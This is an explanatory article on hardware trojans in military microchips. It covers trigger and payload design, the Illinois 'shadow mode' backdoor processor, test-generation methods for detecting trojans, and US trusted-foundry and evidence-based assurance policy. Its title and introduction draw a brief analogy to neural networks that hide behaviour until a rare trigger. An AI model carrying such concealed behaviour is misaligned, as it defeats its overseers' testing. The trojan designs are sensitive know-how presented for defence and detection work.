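# Detecting hidden malicious functions in military microchips, and what it teaches about finding concealed aims in AI

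## What is a hardware trojan?

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a microchip that makes it do something its user did not ask for, such as shutting down on an outside signal or leaking a cipher key. Most trojans lie dormant until a particular condition occurs, and until then the chip works normally. The name comes from software, where a Trojan horse is a harmful program that passes for a harmless one. In *Hardware Trojans*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2011) point out that a hardware trojan has advantages over a software one because it sits below every program on the machine, including the security programs, and stays for as long as the chip is in use.

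The US Department of Defense took up the problem in October 2003, when Deputy Secretary Paul Wolfowitz set out a strategy for obtaining chips the department could trust. In February 2005, a Defense Science Board task force of outside advisers published *High Performance Microchip Supply*. DARPA (the department's research agency) and academic researchers later cited the report as a reason for their own work. Since then, the department has accredited suppliers, and DARPA has funded methods for finding trojans in chips from unaccredited ones. Developers of neural networks now face a related problem, because a trained network can also have a behavior that appears only under a rare condition.

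### From specification to silicon

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds millions or billions of microscopic switches called transistors. A few transistors make a logic gate, which takes in signals that are each 0 or 1 and outputs another. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Chip design begins with a specification, which states what the chip must do. Engineers then write register-level code, which resembles a computer program and describes how values move between the chip's small internal stores (its registers) at each tick of the clock. Beaumont and colleagues note that someone on the design team could add a malicious function at either stage by changing one paragraph of the specification or adding one line of code. Design teams also buy ready-made pieces of circuit, called third-party blocks, from other companies, and many vendors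 supply these only in a compiled form that the buyer cannot readily inspect.

Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them. Most gates are standard cells, ready-made designs from a library, which are reused many thousands of times. Other software arranges the gates and routes the wires, producing the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. An attacker who controls the design software could alter the circuit at any of these steps. In DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), Dean Collins, then deputy director of the agency's microsystems office, described the tools as proprietary programs with many millions of lines of code, possibly written abroad, which change version constantly and may have to "call home" to do part of their job.

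Until this point, the chip exists only as a file. A mask maker turns the layout into masks, the stencils through which a factory projects each layer's pattern onto silicon. A foundry, a factory that makes chips from other companies' designs, then builds the circuit on round wafers. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) lists who could interfere here: the foundry itself, a single rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the layout file on its way to the foundry. Workers then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them, and distributors sell them. Anyone along that route could swap one chip for another. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can be changed even later, because the buyer configures its logic after manufacture and an intruder could configure it again. The alternative is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip made for one purpose.

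Specialists disagree about how many of these steps are exposed. Xue, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, list seven points of attack: the design team, the vendors of blocks, the design tools, the foundry, the testers, the distributors and the FPGA. An earlier classification by Chakraborty, Narasimhan and Bhunia treated the specification, the test of the packaged chip and its use in the field as safe. Beaumont and colleagues reply that an untrusted party could in practice influence every stage. The Defense Science Board rated the risk as very high at the steps where people handle the design database directly and at the delivery of finished chips. It also noted that an attacker with access during design can affect every unit produced, while one with later access can choose a victim. Soviet agents did the latter in the early 1980s, when they intercepted typewriters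 bound for the US embassy in Moscow and modified them to copy what the staff typed.

A defender can compare a chip with a trusted design, which is a version of the design assumed to be free of tampering. Which version the defender can trust depends on where the trojan might have entered. If only the foundry is under suspicion, the defender can use the layout sent to the foundry, and a difference between it and the silicon is a warning. If the trojan came in with a third-party block, it is already in that layout, so the finished chip will match the layout despite containing the trojan.

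### Trigger and payload

The trigger of a trojan is the condition that switches the dormant function on, and the payload is what the function then does. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) gives an example that needs hardly any circuitry. Suppose that a wire somewhere in the chip carries a signal P, and that two other wires, T1 and T2, almost never carry a 1 at the same moment. The attacker interrupts the P wire and inserts two gates. An AND gate reads T1 and T2. An exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ, combines the result with P:

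P′ = P ⊕ (T1 ∧ T2)

When T1 or T2 is 0, the bracket is 0 and P′ equals P, so the rest of the chip receives the correct signal. When both are 1, P′ is the opposite of P. If P carries the result of a permission check, inverting it for one clock cycle may be all the attacker needs.

The attacker chooses how rarely the payload fires. If T1 and T2 were each 1 once in a thousand ticks, independently of each other, both would be 1 about once in a million ticks. Beaumont and colleagues describe a trigger that compares the address on a bus (the bundle of wires that carries data or addresses around a chip) with a single 32-bit value, which random traffic would match about once in 4.3 billion tries. Other triggers depend on past events. A counter can set off the payload after a fixed number of clock ticks, and a slightly larger circuit can respond to eight particular bytes in order, even with other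 traffic in between. Some trojans have no trigger. For example, a manufacturer can alter a process so that the chips wear out early.

Payloads vary widely. Some corrupt a calculation, drain a battery or disable the chip. In a design by Jin and Makris, described in the Australian review, an encryption chip leaks its 56-bit key through its own radio link. Each 64-bit block of encrypted data carries one bit of the key, so an eavesdropper needs 56 blocks to recover all of it. The bits are hidden in variations of signal strength or frequency small enough to fall within normal manufacturing tolerance.

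### The Illinois malicious processor

Each of those circuits serves a single purpose, but in 2008 King, Tucek and colleagues at the University of Illinois built a more general one. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* describes how they altered the Leon3, an open-source processor, and ran it on an FPGA board with a complete Linux operating system. Their simpler version attacks memory protection, the mechanism that keeps ordinary programs out of the operating system's own data. Once a chosen string of bytes has passed over the data bus, the processor stops enforcing this protection, and any program can give itself full control of the machine. The change added 959 gates to the original 1,787,958, an increase of 0.05%.

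A second version adds a hidden operating mode, called "shadow mode", using 1,341 additional gates (0.08%) and 117 lines of code on top of 11,195. To use it, the attacker sends the machine an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to inspect the packet before discarding it, which brings the trigger bytes into the processor. The added circuitry detects them and loads the contents of the packet as a small program into a reserved part of the processor's cache, its on-chip memory, hidden from other software. The program then checks every login and lets anyone who types the password "letmein" into any account. After one successful login, it unloads itself.

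The attack hardly slowed the machine. King and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.34% on their test programs, compared with 1.32% when they logged in to an unaltered processor with the real password and stole the same file. The slowdown reached 13% only when they left shadow mode on throughout.

The gate counts exclude the malicious program, which arrives in the packet. The team also made its changes in the register-level code, as an insider at a design company could, whereas a foundry would have to fit the same gates into a finished layout. On a bigger chip, however, the added gates would be a tiny share of the total. Collins told Defense One in 2008, for *Building trust into integrated circuits*, that an extra 1,000 transistors could do "very interesting things" and would probably escape notice among a billion. At about four transistors per simple gate, shadow mode would account for about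 five millionths of such a chip's transistors.

### Bugs, counterfeits and private functions

Chips can also malfunction because of accidental design mistakes. One such mistake made Intel's Pentium processor of the 1990s give wrong answers to certain divisions, beyond the fourth significant digit. If someone planted the same fault on purpose and added a trigger so that it occurred only rarely, it would be a trojan. Beaumont and colleagues think this is conceivable.

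Counterfeiters commit fraud for money. They pass off salvaged or low-grade chips as new, or have an unknown factory make clones, and the part only has to work well enough to sell. Counterfeits can also contain hardware trojans. Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) warned that some copies might have altered functions, and that a counterfeit could contain malicious circuitry to be activated later.

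Undocumented features are harder to classify. Manufacturers build in circuits for testing and debugging, and sometimes functions for their own use, without telling the buyer. In his 2008 paper for DARPA, Collins mentioned "private" functions in FPGAs and "unused" ones in third-party blocks, either of which might serve a purpose the maker never intended. The Illinois group built part of shadow mode by extending the debugging hardware that many processors already contain. All these cases differ in what somebody intended, which an examiner cannot determine from the circuit. DARPA's TRUST program, which Collins was describing, therefore looked for changes of any kind, whatever the motive.

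### Why the worry is military

The Department of Defense uses the same chips as banks and telephone companies, but it has an unusual combination of high stakes and little influence over the industry. According to American Affairs, the department and NASA were almost the only customers for integrated circuits in the first four years of production. The Defense Science Board put the defense share of the market at 7% in the 1970s and 1–2% by 2005, when it was roughly $3.6 billion of $214 billion in worldwide sales. A customer of that size cannot tell the industry where to build. A leading factory cost close to $3 billion, and chip companies were handing manufacture to foundries, mostly in East Asia. Taiwan alone had about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity. The board expected 59 plants of the most advanced type worldwide by the end of 2005, 16 of them in the United States. It was sure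 that one of those 16 could make trusted chips for the department, and thought that at most three could.

The risk grows as weapons age, because a weapon may serve for decades while its chips go out of production within years. The Defense Science Board found that many chips were near the end of their commercial life by the time the weapon that used them entered production. The department must then search the market for old stock or have the part redesigned, which gives an adversary another chance to tamper with it. According to the National Academies workshop record, the Air Force is the largest consumer of obsolete chip technology, and more than half the parts that keep its equipment running come from the grey market, outside the manufacturers' own sales channels. The number of chips in each weapon adds to the difficulty. Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* quotes IEEE Spectrum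 estimates of several hundred to more than a thousand chips in one F-35 fighter. Subcontractors choose most of the chips in a weapon, and the board found that even the main contractors knew little about where those chips came from.

### Finding tampering after manufacture

The Defense Science Board wrote that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication." It held that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering, which means taking a chip apart to recover its circuit, could be relied on to reveal an alteration such as a trojan in a finished chip.

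As evidence, the board cited only a briefing by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, and printed one slide from it. Goodall said that checking a chip through its signals was "probably" a problem like finding a traveling salesman's shortest route, for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. He argued that imaging would have to resolve features of a few nanometers through the package and the upper layers. He expected shortcuts to exist but doubted they would be good enough for war. These were one expert's judgments, unsupported by measurements. They concerned tests that leave the chip intact, and the slide contains no argument against reverse engineering.

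The board asked for research into ways to detect alterations and for an annual competition to test defenses, but it warned that a matched change to hardware and software could be impossible to detect. Its general advice was to manage the risk, because avoiding it altogether would cost too much. Even imperfect detection had some value, because an adversary's decision to tamper would depend partly on the chance of getting caught.

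DARPA chose two probabilities to measure that chance. The detection probability (Pd) is the chance that a method flags a real alteration. The false-alarm probability (Pfa) is the chance that it flags something unaltered, which may be a single gate or a whole chip. Figures for gates and chips are not interchangeable. Pd and Pfa have to be reported together, because a method that flags everything has a perfect Pd but is useless.

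Chips have so many gates that the probability of false alarm (Pfa) must be very low. Suppose a method examines the Illinois processor with shadow mode gate by gate, with a Pd of 90% and a Pfa of 0.1%. It would flag about 1,207 of the 1,341 added gates and about 1,788 of the original ones, so three in five flags would be false. Reducing the false flags to about two would require a Pfa of one in a million.

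## Why does ordinary testing miss a dormant circuit?

Manufacturers test chips to find defects. A tester applies a pattern of 0s and 1s to the chip's inputs and checks the outputs against the design. Software generates the patterns from the netlist, typically by assuming that one wire is stuck at 0 or 1 and finding an input that would reveal the fault. A gate that an attacker has added is not in the netlist, so no pattern targets it. Jain, Zhou and Guin (2021), in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, add that the foundry often runs these tests itself. It therefore has the patterns and can choose a trigger that none of them sets off.

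Dean Collins of DARPA told Defense One that industry procedures called only for checking that a chip could do what it was designed to do. In his 2008 paper for DARPA, he called this gap the "if-and-only-if" problem. Suppose a chip should unlock a region of memory if, and only if, a program has permission. To test the "if", an engineer grants permission and sees whether the memory unlocks. The "only if" means that the memory must stay locked for every other input, in every state the chip can be in. Collins was writing about design software, which checks for the required functions and generally does not look for extra ones, but tests of finished chips have the same gap.

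Design teams often measure how thorough their simulations are by code coverage, the share of the design's code that the simulation has run. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, a 2018 survey, warns that a trojan may remain in a design with 100% coverage. A line of code that compares the data bus with a secret value counts as covered once it runs, even if the two never match.

### How long a random search takes

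Suppose a trigger fires only when k bits have particular values, and a random test sets each bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each test then has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of firing the trigger, so it takes 2ᵏ tests on average. At a billion tests a second, the average wait is about 4 seconds for 32 bits, a little over three days for 48 bits and about 585 years for 64 bits. After 2ᵏ random tests, there is still a 37% chance that the trigger has not fired, and reducing that chance to 1% takes 4.6 times as many tests.

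A circuit that recognizes k bits needs about k − 1 two-input AND gates, plus inverters for the bits that must be 0. Going from 32 bits to 64 therefore requires the attacker to add only a few dozen gates, but makes the search 4.3 billion times longer.

Even if a test fires the trigger, the tester may not notice the result. If the payload inverts a signal that the rest of the chip isn't using at that moment, the outputs will be correct. A payload that leaks a key by radio may never change an output at all.

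### Sequences, counters and elapsed time

Triggers that depend on past events can take much longer to find. Consider a trigger that needs two particular 32-bit values, in order, on a bus that carries a billion random values a second. If the circuit remembers the first value until the second arrives, the average wait is about 9 seconds. If the second has to follow immediately, the two values amount to a single 64-bit condition, and the average wait is 585 years. The sequence is much harder to hit in the second case because the circuit starts again after a wrong value.

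If a 16-bit counter requires a 32-bit condition to occur 65,536 times, the average wait rises from 4 seconds to more than three days. A counter that counts clock ticks needs no rare input, and testers can't speed it up by choosing different inputs. At a billion ticks a second, a 56-bit counter takes 2.3 years to fill.

Jain and colleagues also describe an analog trigger, designed by Yang and others, that has no counter. A small capacitor gains a little charge each time a neighboring wire switches, and the charge slowly leaks away. The payload fires only if the wire switches often enough, for long enough, to push the voltage past a threshold. A test that puts the right values on the wire but switches it too slowly will not fire the payload.

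Testers can partly overcome triggers that require a sequence of inputs. Designers usually connect a chip's registers in a scan chain, which lets a tester load any value into them directly instead of supplying the inputs that would normally produce it. But Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker would leave the trojan's own registers out of the chain. If the attacker included them, the tester could set the trojan's counter, and the chip would fail its manufacturing test because the chain would contain registers that are not in the design.

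### DARPA's 64-bit adder

The slides *DARPA "TRUST in IC's" Effort* (Collins, 2007) use a 64-bit adder to show how little a successful test may reveal. The adder has 2,048 transistors, on a chip with a million. *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program* (Tatum, 2015), a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, explains that two of the transistors have been altered. One change leaves a gate permanently on, and the other takes effect only for a specific input. As a result, the 61st bit is wrong in one case.

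A 64-bit adder accepts 2¹²⁸ pairs of numbers. Testing every pair to find a single one that produces an error would take about 10²² years at a billion pairs a second.

Suppose the tester happens to try the right pair. The wrong sum shows that the adder is faulty but not which transistors were altered, so the tester can only flag all 2,048 transistors in the adder. These include both altered ones, so the detection probability (Pd) is 100%. The other 2,046 are false alarms, which out of a million transistors is a false-alarm probability (Pfa) of about 0.2%. DARPA's limit for the first phase of its TRUST program was 0.1%. Collins compared this test with a hypothetical examination of individual transistors that found one of the two changes and wrongly flagged four other transistors. Its Pd was only 50%, but its Pfa was 0.0004%.

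A wrong sum is enough for a buyer who only wants to reject bad chips, but an investigator needs to locate the fault. Tatum argues that knowing how an attacker made a change helps to identify the stage of the supply chain where it happened and to predict the next attack. The wrong sum alone does not establish that there was an attack, since a manufacturing defect could cause the same error.

### Tests aimed at rare signals

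Testers can do better than random patterns if they guess how an attacker would build a trigger, but they cannot try every possibility. In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009) calculated that a circuit of only 451 gates could have about a billion different triggers of up to four signals, and about 100 billion different trojans when the choice of which signal to corrupt is included. They therefore looked for a modest set of tests that would probably activate most triggers.

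The MERO method starts from a trusted netlist. It simulates 100,000 random input patterns and records how often each internal signal is 0 and how often it is 1. A signal is "rare" if it takes one of those values less than a chosen fraction of the time, 20% in the main experiments. MERO then flips the bits of the random patterns one at a time, starting with the patterns that produce the most rare values, and keeps each flip that increases the number of rare values. It aims to make every rare signal take its rare value at least N times, where N is usually 1,000.

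The reasoning is statistical. Let a trigger consist of q independent signals whose rare values have probabilities p₁ to p_q. If the first signal takes its rare value N times, the expected number of times that all of them coincide is roughly

S = N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q

With N = 1,000 and every probability equal to 0.1, a two-signal trigger should fire about 100 times and a four-signal trigger about once. For an eight-signal trigger, the expected number of firings, S, is 0.0001.

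On eight standard benchmark circuits, MERO activated 93.5% of a random sample of four-signal triggers. In 82.8% of cases, the effect also reached a point where a tester could see it. Ordinary tests for stuck wires activated 19.7%. Random patterns activated 88.7%, so MERO's main advantage on these small circuits was that it needed about 85% fewer patterns. MERO was less successful when the trigger condition had to advance a counter. On one circuit, its coverage of two-signal triggers fell from 96% without a counter to 80% with a 32-state counter, while coverage by random patterns fell from 94% to 49%.

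Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, tried MERO on larger designs and triggers of eight signals, and it largely failed. In most of the circuits, some signals were so rare that MERO almost never activated them, let alone 1,000 times. Even in a small circuit where MERO activated every rare signal at least 1,000 times, it fired only half the triggers.

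The TARMAC method looks for inputs that produce many rare values at once. It starts with one rare signal and adds others in random order. After each addition, a logic solver checks whether any input could give all the chosen signals their rare values together. If none could, TARMAC drops the new signal. When no more signals can be added, the solver's input becomes a test. A test that produces 200 rare values together fires any trigger that depends on eight of them, and about 55 trillion such triggers are possible.

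*DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random order with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. The program gets a larger reward for assembling a larger compatible set. On MIPS, a small open-source processor of about 23,500 gates, *DETERRENT* needed 1,304 tests where TARMAC used 25,000. The table gives the share of sampled triggers that each method activated.

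| Tests | Eight benchmark circuits, four-signal triggers (Chakraborty and colleagues) | MIPS processor, eight-signal triggers (Lyu and Mishra) | MIPS processor, four-signal triggers (Gohil and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 88.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard defect tests | 19.7% | not tested | 0% |
| MERO | 93.5% | 0.2% | not tested |
| TARMAC | not tested | 95.6% | 100% |
| DETERRENT | not tested | not tested | 97% |

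The columns are not directly comparable because the studies sampled different triggers and defined "rare" differently. Lyu and Mishra set the threshold for the processor at 0.5%, compared with 20% in MERO.

### What the coverage figures assume

All three methods assume that the attacker builds the trigger from a few rare signals. Chakraborty and colleagues expected conventional tests to catch triggers made of more common signals. That is reasonable for a trigger of four signals, but each bit of the 64-bit trigger described earlier is 1 half the time, and the full combination would still take centuries to find by chance. Lyu and Mishra argue that an attacker will use few signals to save space and power and to avoid detection through side channels, which are physical by-products of computation such as power use. This constraint is weak on a large chip, since a 64-bit comparison needs roughly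 60 to 130 gates, less than 0.01% of the processor that the Illinois group altered.

Long triggers also weaken TARMAC. It works well when the compatible sets are much larger than the trigger, because many different sets will then contain it. Lyu and Mishra acknowledge that a tester would have to list every compatible set if the trigger were about as large as the sets. In the worst case, n rare signals have about 3^(n/3) such sets, a 160-digit number for 1,000 signals.

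The methods also need a netlist to identify which signals are rare. MERO and DETERRENT start from a trusted netlist, while TARMAC can also analyze one that may already contain a trojan. All three assume that a scan chain lets the tester control all the original registers.

A more serious objection is that researchers tested their methods on randomly placed trojans. Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ATTRITION*, found this in the evaluations of all eight detection methods they reviewed, including MERO and TARMAC. The test designs had at most about 25,000 gates, while practical blocks have at least a few hundred thousand. Trojans that the team placed deliberately to avoid detection evaded the leading logic tests, on average, 47 times as often as randomly placed ones. A reported coverage of 95% therefore measures performance against an attacker who makes no effort to avoid the tests.

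### Testing a processor without its netlist

A military buyer of commercial chips rarely has the netlist. Hasan, Paria and colleagues tried to work around this in *COVERT* (2026) by studying a different processor. Processors that run the same instruction set share many internal events, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address. The team ran ordinary benchmark programs on an open-source processor and noted which events were rare. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write short programs to cause those events. If a program failed to compile, ran too long or didn't cause its event, the model received a description of the failure and tried again.

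The team then ran the programs on two other open-source processors, which stood in for purchased chips. The programs triggered 253 of the 304 rarest events (83%) on one processor and 86 of 101 (85%) on the other. "Rarest" mostly meant signals that held their less common value at most 5% of the time. For triggers that combined several events in sequence, coverage on the first processor ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic. The fetching events were harder to trigger because they depend on the state of the cache, which the model's short loops did not change enough.

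These results show that tests can carry over from one processor to another, but the trial was easier than a real inspection. The team excluded signals that never changed during the benchmark programs when choosing events from the first processor, and an attacker might well prefer those signals. Hasan and colleagues also expect coverage to fall when the purchased chip has features that the studied one lacks, such as error correction. Finally, they scored the programs by watching internal signals in a simulation, whereas the owner of a real chip sees only its outputs and could activate a trojan's trigger without noticing.

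## What does a trusted foundry guarantee?

Tests of a finished chip can easily miss a dormant circuit, so the Department of Defense has paid close attention to who makes its chips. A trusted foundry is a factory accredited by the department's Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA). DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. DMEA assesses the supplier but does not search its chips for hidden circuits, so accreditation comes with no detection probability (Pd).

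DMEA still says that a trusted source in the program keeps an assured chain of custody, protects the supply from disruption, prevents tampering and shields the design from reverse engineering. An independent panel accepted only part of this. Congress had ordered the review, and Victoria Coleman, chief scientist of the Air Force, assembled 27 experts from government, defense contractors, the chip industry and universities. In *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), the panel found that a trusted foundry mainly keeps secrets from leaking. On tampering, it found that the program "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice is enough.

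### What DMEA accredits

DMEA accredits eight kinds of service, including design, mask making, manufacture, packaging, testing, brokerage and combining several customers' designs. A buyer who wants only vetted suppliers to handle a chip from start to finish has to find an accredited supplier for each step.

To qualify, a company must obtain security clearances for its site and staff. A clearance is the government's decision, after an investigation, that a company or person may handle secrets. The main rule is Instruction 5200.44, reissued as the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). It makes the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency responsible for granting the clearances, and DMEA for reviewing every accreditation once a year. An accredited foundry can make chips for secret programs, up to the level of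 its clearance.

Accreditation does not guarantee a company orders. Blessing (2025) explains in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* that most accredited suppliers received no yearly contract and could only cite their status when they bid for government work.

### Which chips the rule covers

The department first issued Instruction 5200.44 in November 2012. The current version requires chips that are both custom-designed and custom-manufactured to come from an accredited supplier if they go into a national security system or another critical system, or serve a specific military purpose. In practice, these are military ASICs. The rule does not cover commercial chips or ordinary FPGAs, which manufacturers sell in the same form to all customers.

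The rule therefore covers a small part of what the military uses. In slides from October 2014, the Department of Defense (2014) said custom ASICs made up about 10% of its chips that contain logic. Coleman's panel found that the "vast majority" of the department's chip purchases did not go through the trusted supply chain. It also noted that most makers of commercial chips, including FPGAs, have part of their supply chain overseas.

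For FPGAs, the National Security Agency (NSA) and three military laboratories publish advice instead. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* sorts parts into three levels of assurance, based on how much the country would suffer if the whole system failed and how much the system depends on the part. Separate reports list threats and countermeasures for each level.

Even a custom ASIC can be exempt from the requirement to use a trusted supplier. If none is available, the head of the military service or agency concerned may approve another supplier after considering the risks. Blessing writes that the department has often waived the requirement because of cost or schedule, and that many contractors have been able to avoid it.

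### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

The program grew out of the strategy Paul Wolfowitz set out in October 2003. The department could not afford its own modern factory, so in 2004 it joined the NSA in setting up the Trusted Foundry Program around a contract with IBM, then the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips the military and the intelligence agencies needed. A new NSA office, the Trusted Access Program Office, managed the contract. This history appears in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak's (2015) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs.

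In 2006, the department began accrediting suppliers of older technology as well. By August 2014, it had 64 accredited suppliers, of which IBM and 15 others could manufacture chips. Industry officials told GAO that buyers made little use of the others because those suppliers lacked IBM's technology. The industry names each manufacturing generation by a length in nanometers. Newer generations have smaller numbers and fit more transistors into the same area. GAO counted 90 nanometers or less as leading-edge, and only IBM offered trusted leading-edge chips that met the department's needs.

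In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries. According to Coleman, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them. GlobalFoundries had its headquarters in the United States, but its main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government. US regulators approved the sale, which closed in July 2015. The department moved IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary.

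GAO found no alternative to these factories in the near term. Mak testified that the Defense Department's strategy had addressed the risks of malicious content getting in and secrets getting out, but had ignored the risk of depending on one company. The 2005 Defense Science Board report had called for urgent action on supply ten years earlier. Running a leading-edge factory could cost several billion dollars a year, on top of construction costs. By comparison, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) shows $69 million for the Trusted Foundry budget line in fiscal 2017.

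In 2018, GlobalFoundries surprised the department again by deciding not to develop any chip generation beyond 12 nanometers, while its largest competitors continued. The trusted program could then no longer promise the military the most advanced chips. On March 31, 2023, DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process at its plant in Malta, New York. That September, the department gave the company a ten-year, $3.1 billion contract for chips of 12 nanometers and larger. Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything more advanced.

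### Trusting data instead of people

By then, the department had spent three years on a different approach, which it called quantifiable assurance. The idea is to have an ordinary commercial factory make the chips and to collect evidence about each part as it is designed and manufactured. The panel described this as trusting data, whereas using a trusted foundry depends on trusting humans. Split manufacturing, which divides a chip between two foundries, is another way to use a factory that the buyer does not trust.

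Chip factories already measure small variations at every step because defects cost them money. A buyer can use these records to look for signs of interference. If a batch of wafers waited longer than usual between two steps, someone may have had time to tamper with it. If one customer's batch went through different settings from the rest, the buyer can ask why. The records can also show whether the factory made more chips than the customer ordered. During design, engineers can arrange the gates in ways that make a malicious circuit harder to insert or easier to notice.

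The approach came out of a program to build a new military GPS receiver. The receiver uses M-code, an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or fake, and its chip needed a manufacturing process that no accredited supplier offered. The Pentagon's acquisition office refused to exempt the program from Instruction 5200.44. The program's managers then listed protective measures for using a commercial foundry, and the office approved the plan as a pilot. They also kept the military features out of the chip until after manufacture, so the State Department ruled that arms-export rules did not apply to the chip as it left the factory. Getting access to the foundry this way took more than two years.

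Coleman's panel concluded that the GPS program had shown commercial foundries can meet the department's requirements. However, the chip was still in design and verification in 2023. The program had shown that the department could get permission to use a commercial foundry, but there was no finished chip to examine for security.

### The case for each approach

Supporters of quantifiable assurance argue that the most advanced factories are commercial and will not reorganize themselves for the military, which buys so little from them. These factories are also highly automated, which leaves less for a cleared worker to supervise. The Senate Armed Services Committee made this case in July 2022, when it ordered the review. It considered the data-based approach more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries, because the approach would need no classified facilities or cleared staff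 and would use checks that chip companies already apply to millions of chips a day.

The argument for accreditation is partly legal. Export rules restrict some designs to US persons, and only people with clearances may see classified ones. Process data cannot satisfy either requirement. The trusted program's contracts also guarantee access for small military orders, which commercial factories have little reason to accept. In slides for a defense conference, Chesebrough (2023) added that the program protects against supply disruptions after a part's commercial life ends, which matters for weapons that serve for decades.

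The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. The department had told its inspector general that it could not plan the change until someone had proved that quantifiable assurance protected chips at least as well as a trusted foundry. The Senate committee feared that this was an "insurmountable hurdle", since it is hard to prove that any security model works. The committee had a good point, because the department did not know how often a trusted foundry lets tampering through and so could not compare the two approaches. Coleman's panel wrote that it was reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared staff had not subverted the manufacturing process.

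The change was also late. Congress had required new security standards for the department's chip purchases by January 1, 2021, but the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the responsible office had started only in July 2020 and was still writing them. In April 2021, the NSA declined to help lead the work, which would have included analyzing possible threats, because it could not expand its capacity in time.

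A pilot called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP) gave the first practical results. Design teams from two contractors completed three chip designs using two foundries, and both foundries supplied the data the government requested. The checks found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. But staff had to compile the reports by hand, and companies' reluctance to share proprietary data was a major barrier. The pilot covered only the lowest of the three levels of assurance and left out packaging. It also treated every threat as equally likely and equally damaging.

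RAMP did not measure how many deliberately inserted trojans the data would reveal, so quantifiable assurance has no published probability of detection either. The evidence it relies on also comes largely from the foundry being examined. A rogue worker may be unable to change the automated records, but a foundry that took part in the tampering could falsify them.

### What the 2023 panel concluded

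The panel called the choice between the two approaches a "false dichotomy" and recommended using both. A program with a classified design could have it made by cleared staff while collecting process data as a check on them. The panel rejected the name "quantifiable assurance", however, because it thought analysts could evaluate assurance from evidence but not put a number on it.

The panel rated the risk at each stage of a custom chip's life, taking into account the protections available at the time. A rating of "Depends on program" means that the likelihood of an attack depends mainly on decisions by the program that orders the chip.

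| Stage | Risk that someone alters the chip | Risk that secrets leak |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on program |
| Verification of the design | Medium to high | Depends on program |
| Mask making | Medium to low | Low |
| Wafer manufacture | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing of finished chips | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Depends on program |

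The panel judged mask making and wafer manufacture, the two steps the department had worked hardest to protect, to be the safest. It thought that altering a chip or a process in a modern factory without detection would be extremely difficult, and it advised the department against making these steps a priority for new spending. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, summarized the recommendation as more money for quantifiable assurance and less for the trusted foundry.

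The ratings are the consensus of experts and, unlike a measured probability of detection (Pd), are not based on a trial. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* treats the threat from inside the factory as more serious. The panel also said that the trusted foundry approach focuses only on fabrication, although DMEA accredits companies for design, packaging and testing too. Those accreditations help only when programs use accredited suppliers, and the panel found that some custom chips did not go through them.

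### The rules and contracts since 2024

The department kept accreditation as its first choice. When it reissued Instruction 5200.44 in February 2024, it kept the accreditation requirement for custom chips and still allowed the head of a service or agency to approve an exception.

The instruction defines assurance as confidence that a system works as intended, "and only as intended", and has no known vulnerabilities. "Only as intended" is the half of Collins's "if-and-only-if" problem that ordinary testing leaves out. But the instruction's separate definition of hardware assurance omits those words. It requires only that the hardware work as intended and have no known vulnerabilities, so a chip with an undiscovered trojan could meet it for years.

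In June 2025, the Department of Defense added a second rule, Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025). It replaces "quantifiable" with "evidence-based", in line with the panel's objection. Military services and agencies must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. For their needs in general, they may use accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance, or another risk-based method that the head of the service or agency approves. The evidence can include test results, a chip's security features, precautions against counterfeits and a plan for managing third-party designs. Using an accredited supplier also counts as evidence.

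The instruction sets no minimum amount of evidence. Blessing found no public document that specifies what a chip must achieve to count as trusted, and he notes that senior officials can waive the requirements. A program manager who is short of time therefore has wide freedom to decide how much evidence is enough.

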